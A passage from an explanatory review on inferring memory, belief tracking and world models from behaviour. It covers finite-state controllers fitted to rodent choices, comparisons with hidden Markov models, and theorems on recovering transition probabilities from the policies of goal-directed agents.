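The limit is only a minimum, since the lookup table with more than two million entries produces the same five rows. We also can't infer from it what the memory is for. The controller that listens three times and then opens the left door, whatever it hears, needs four internal states, almost as many as the counter, but none of them carries information about the tiger.

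A system may also need much less memory than its design suggests. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* describes a simulated agent that adds up the digits it receives, then takes action A if the total is even and B if it is odd. The total grows without limit, but only its parity affects the agent's behaviour. Two internal states are enough to track parity, and a third covers the first action, which the agent picks at random.

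#### Controllers that change state at random

Random changes of state weaken the argument, because a history then leads to a probability distribution over internal states instead of a single state. The same study gives an example from rats that heard clicks on both sides and earned water by going to the side with more. The simplest controller that fits their choices well has two states for accumulating evidence, "left" and "right", and two more for making the choice. When a click comes from the side opposite its current state, the controller switches with a probability of about 0.21.

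If this controller is equally likely to start in either state, it goes right with probability 0.61 after one click on the right, 0.69 after two and 0.75 after three. Every extra click changes the probability, so an observer who counted a separate memory state for each probability would conclude that the memory was unlimited.

Counting the linearly independent rows in a table of response probabilities avoids this mistake. The table has a row for each history and a column for each possible future response, and each entry is the probability of that response after that history. Each row is a weighted average of the rows that the internal states would produce on their own, so the number of linearly independent rows can't exceed the number of internal states. For the rats' final choices, every row is a mixture of "certainly left" and "certainly right", so there are only two independent rows, however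 many clicks the rats hear.

### Inferring a controller from choices

In most experiments the observer can't present every history that might matter, and has to work from the choices the animal happened to make. The researchers behind the rat analysis developed a method for this. They assume a finite-state controller with M internal states and estimate three sets of probabilities: ρ(m) for starting in state m, π(a|m) for taking action a in state m, and g(m′|m,a,y) for moving from m to m′ after action a and observation y. The probability of a sequence of actions, given the observations, is

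Σ ρ(m₀) Πₜ π(aₜ|mₜ) g(mₜ₊₁|mₜ,aₜ,yₜ)

where the sum covers every possible sequence of internal states. The best controller is the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. No term describes how the environment produces observations, so the researchers don't need a model of the task.

This search can get stuck on a controller that is only locally best, so the method starts with many random controllers and repeatedly moves each one towards the best that it and the others have found. The researchers run the whole search several times for each M and keep the controller that best predicts data left out of the fitting.

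They applied the method to mice choosing between two ports in the 80/20 reversal task described earlier. They used 126 of the 159 choice sequences for fitting and the other 33 for checking. Predictions improved markedly as the number of internal states increased from two to four, but very little beyond that. With many more states, some became disconnected from the rest, which suggests that those states weren't needed to explain the data.

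The four states form a line. At one end the controller nearly always chooses left, and at the other it nearly always chooses right. In each of the two middle states, it favours one side but sometimes chooses the other. Rewards move the controller towards the ends, and failures move it towards the middle. In simulations, the middle states became active just after the ports swapped, so the researchers call them switch detectors.

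#### Comparison with other models

The researchers compared these controllers with hidden Markov models, a standard family in which an unseen internal state affects the probability of each action. The table shows how the models differ.

| Model | What affects the next internal state | What affects the action |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Current state | Current state |
| Hidden Markov model with a generalised linear model | Current state | Current state and observation |
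| Input-output hidden Markov model | Current state and observation | Current state and observation |
| Finite-state controller | Current state, observation and action | Current state |

None of the hidden Markov models captured the mice's behaviour. Some learned the immediate link between a reward and the next choice, but not the mice's tendency to commit to a side. This is probably because a reward on the left and a reward on the right require opposite responses. A controller whose internal state doesn't record its own choice can't reliably distinguish the two.

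This is good evidence that the mice's memory combines actions with outcomes. It isn't evidence for or against Bayesian updating, because none of these rival models computes a belief or learns values. A mouse that used beliefs would become more certain after rewards and less certain after failures, and a mouse that learned values incrementally would shift its preferences in much the same way.

The researchers write that the internal state of such a controller "generalizes the notion of belief" found in Bayesian agents. This is reasonable if it means that both summarise the past to choose actions. However, the fitting procedure doesn't require the states to represent probabilities or to change by Bayes' rule. The researchers also suggest that the end states encode confidence that one side is better, but this is an interpretation of the fitted states that the method doesn't test.

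### Why a better fit does not identify the mechanism

Several controllers can fit equally well because they behave identically. The study found this with a simulated agent that moves up a chemical gradient by comparing its last two observations. Different sets of probabilities gave exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data could have separated them. The researchers regard them as equally valid descriptions of the agent's strategy. That is fair for describing a strategy, but an experimenter who wants to know what happens inside the agent needs to choose between them.

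The rat data show how different two such descriptions can be. A controller with five internal states predicted the rats' choices slightly better than the one with four. The researchers then proved that the five-state controller's predictions match those of a leaky competing accumulator, a model in which two continuous quantities gather evidence for left and right and inhibit each other. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether the rats used a few discrete states or two continuous quantities.

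The number of states also depends on the data. With two actions and two observations, the method must estimate 22 parameters for two internal states, 76 for four and 280 for eight, so a small dataset is enough to fit only a small controller. The levelling off at four states means that adding more did little to improve predictions from these 159 sequences. A mouse with a continuous belief could produce the same result if four levels approximate that belief well enough.

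A large enough controller can imitate any behaviour for a limited time. The number of internal states it needs grows as (A × Y)ᵀ, where A is the number of actions, Y the number of observations and T the number of steps. Ten trials of the reversal task would take 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. A good fit is therefore informative only when the controller is small compared with the data.

Slow changes such as fading thirst can look like effects of history, and in a fitted controller they can also look like changes of internal state. The researchers split the data at random, so the sequences they used for checking could come from the same periods as those they used for fitting. They note that effects such as satiation may call for a more careful split.

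A fitted model is better evidence of mechanism if it predicts something outside the data it was fitted to. The researchers note that an inferred controller can predict responses to a newly designed environment, and they suggest recording neural activity in the same animals to see whether the inferred states have identifiable neural counterparts.

### Performance across many goals

A controller fitted to one task may reflect only what that task rewards. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. They prove that if the agent performs well enough, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

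The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
2. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.
3. The agent observes the state fully.
4. The agent's policy is deterministic, and takes a goal as well as the history as input.
5. For every goal up to a given length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

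The number δ measures regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

#### How the queries work

Suppose the observer wants to know the probability p that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The observer asks the agent to return to s and take action a ten times, and offers it a choice between two ways to succeed:

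- The action leads to s′ at most r times.
- The action leads to s′ more than r times.

The agent has to commit to one of them with its first action. It can't affect how often a leads to s′, so the best it can do is choose the more likely outcome.

If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. An observer who sees this switch, and knows nothing else about p, can infer that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, a range that narrows with more repetitions.

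An agent with some regret may switch at the wrong place, but only when the two outcomes have similar chances. With δ = 0.4, the agent may choose the less likely outcome only if its chance is at least 60% of the other's. In the example, this allows a mistake at r = 7 but not at r = 6 or r = 8, so the agent switches at r = 7 or r = 8.

For n above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

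√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table gives this limit for p = 0.5.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the transition probabilities accurately if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception. For a transition with probability p = 0.01, with n = 101 and no regret, the limit on the error is 0.014, which is larger than p itself.

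Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals for the next step, we can't use its choices to put meaningful bounds on any transition probability. This is because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

Another test of the method used agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the fifth assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the method can work even when agents perform well only on average.

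#### What the agent must contain

This result avoids the problem with trivial belief readings. The recovered probabilities have to match those of the real environment, so the observer can't invent one that suits the agent.

However, the theorem by Richens and colleagues is about what information the policy contains, not how the agent uses it. They say they don't show that the agent plans with a model, or what it knows in any deeper sense. A giant table with an action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's assumptions if its entries were good enough, and an observer could recover the same probabilities from it.

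The recovered model also differs from a belief in the sense used here, because it describes how states change rather than which state the world is probably in now. When the agent fully observes the state, there is no hidden state to have beliefs about.

### When the state is hidden

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to environments with hidden states. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose one first action than the other, rather than for a single switch. This requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent with more regret than that could flip a coin every time and reveal nothing. For a fixed δ, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

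The extension to hidden states covers even the case where every state produces the same observation, so the agent never learns anything about where it is. According to the theorem, such an agent still reveals the transition probabilities if it performs well enough.

This is because the observer states the goals in terms of the true hidden states, so success depends on what happens, whether or not the agent can see it. There is also no penalty for taking a long time. After its first action, the agent can therefore move at random, since it will eventually visit s and take action a often enough. It only has to get the first choice right, and that choice depends on p. As Cifuentes notes, the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it.

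An agent could therefore pass this test without tracking the hidden state. Its first action comes before it has any history, and its later actions can ignore every observation. The test shows that the agent's choices reflect how hidden states change, but gives no evidence that the agent estimates the current state.

Cifuentes discusses two changes that would make the situation more realistic. If the goals concerned observations instead of hidden states, an agent could be optimal without information about the underlying world. It is an open question which transitions an observer could then recover. If the agent also had to be quick, moving at random might no longer be optimal, and the theorem might fail.

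Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The original queries combine many sequences, because there are many ways to get, say, seven successes in ten attempts. The simpler queries offer only two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. If an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row, the success probability p must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

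### What a policy alone leaves open

All these results assume that the agent is competent, and an observer can't tell from the policy alone whether it is. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and proves that if an agent performs badly on every goal in some set, an observer can construct a different environment in which the same policy would perform well on all of them. At least one transition probability in this environment is wrong.

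An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't tell whether the agent is competent in the invented environment or incompetent in the real one. This is why Richens and colleagues need to assume that the agent performs well in the real environment, and why the observer has to measure the agent's success as well as its choices.

The guaranteed error can be small. Suppose n is 10, the best possible chance of success is 1, and the observer's standard is a shortfall of at most 10%. If the agent falls more than 50% short of the best possible performance, the theorem guarantees an error of only about 0.02 in one transition probability. The result therefore rules out exact identification more clearly than it rules out a useful approximation.

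Lu and colleagues also question whether agents can be competent at everything. If a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any limit below 100%, some sufficiently long goal makes its shortfall exceed that limit. The original theorem requires competence only up to a chosen depth, but its estimates become accurate only as that depth grows.

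They propose to check one transition at a time instead. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For p = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.02, compared with 0.07 from the original formula. With δ = 0.2, it gives 0.09, slightly worse than the original's 0.08. Longer goals can't remove the second term.

The check also needs the true value of p, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, so it can't discover an unknown probability. In the experiments, transitions that passed had lower errors than the rest, but this is partly because the check itself compares the agent's choices with the true value. A maze experiment is more convincing. Simulated agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when those steps used transitions that had passed, but often got stuck in loops when a similar task used transitions that had failed.

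### Behaviour with the internal states left out

McGregor and colleagues leave internal states out of their description of a system, so they do not have to choose between controllers that behave identically. They represent the system as a transducer, which gives the probability of each possible next action. After an action and an observation, the transducer becomes a new one that describes all later behaviour.

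In the tiger problem, the sequences "left" and "left, right, left" lead to the same transducer, because the optimal controller behaves identically after both. The five rows of the table at the start of this section correspond to five different transducers. The five-state counter and the optimal belief-based controller are the same transducer, so this approach can't distinguish them even in principle.

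An observer can attribute beliefs to a transducer by finding an environment in which it would be optimal. The observer then updates those beliefs by an unusual form of Bayes' rule, which assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. The same assumption makes sense for a sailor who fires flares and can't see whether anyone has noticed. Another flare matters only if the earlier ones failed, so the sailor should act as if they had.

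The environment in this description need not be the real one. Lu and colleagues use the same freedom to invent an environment in which a poor policy looks competent. McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in principle. Their approach is more useful for stating precisely what different controllers have in common than for identifying which one a system uses.

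### What each method can answer

The table compares the methods on the three questions from the first section, about memory, tracking and computation.

| Method | What the observer needs | Memory | Tracking | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a finite-state controller | One task, observed passively | Estimates how many states predict the choices | Yes, if the inferred states follow a hidden state that the observer knows | No |
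| Separating histories | One task, with control over what the system observes | Gives a minimum number of states | Partly, if histories with equal beliefs lead to equal responses | No |
| Asking for many goals | Many tasks, and a measure of success in the real environment | No | No | No, but it can recover transition probabilities |
| Describing behaviour as a transducer | The system's responses to every possible sequence | Gives the same minimum | Only relative to an environment the observer chooses | No |

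Passive observation is easiest to arrange, but controlling the observations protects better against drift. Using many goals adds information about the system's model of the environment, but few animals can take on a new goal without training, and training lets them learn the right response by trial and error.

An experimenter could control both a system's observations and its goals. In the tiger problem, this could mean playing some sounds and then offering the system two bets for the same prize. One pays if the tiger is on the left, and the other pays with a stated probability q. A system that acts on a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left will prefer the first bet when q is below 0.85 and the second when q is above it. Repeating this after other sequences of sounds would show whether the system's implied beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Varying only the sounds or only the goals would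 not show this.

A counter that stores a number for each of its five states could still pass. To detect this, the experimenter would have to announce a new reliability for the sounds and offer the bets before the system could practise, as in a test of Bayesian transfer. A system with only the five stored numbers would give the old answers. A system with a separate set of numbers for every possible reliability could give the right answers, but the memory it needed would grow with the number of reliabilities the experimenter might choose.
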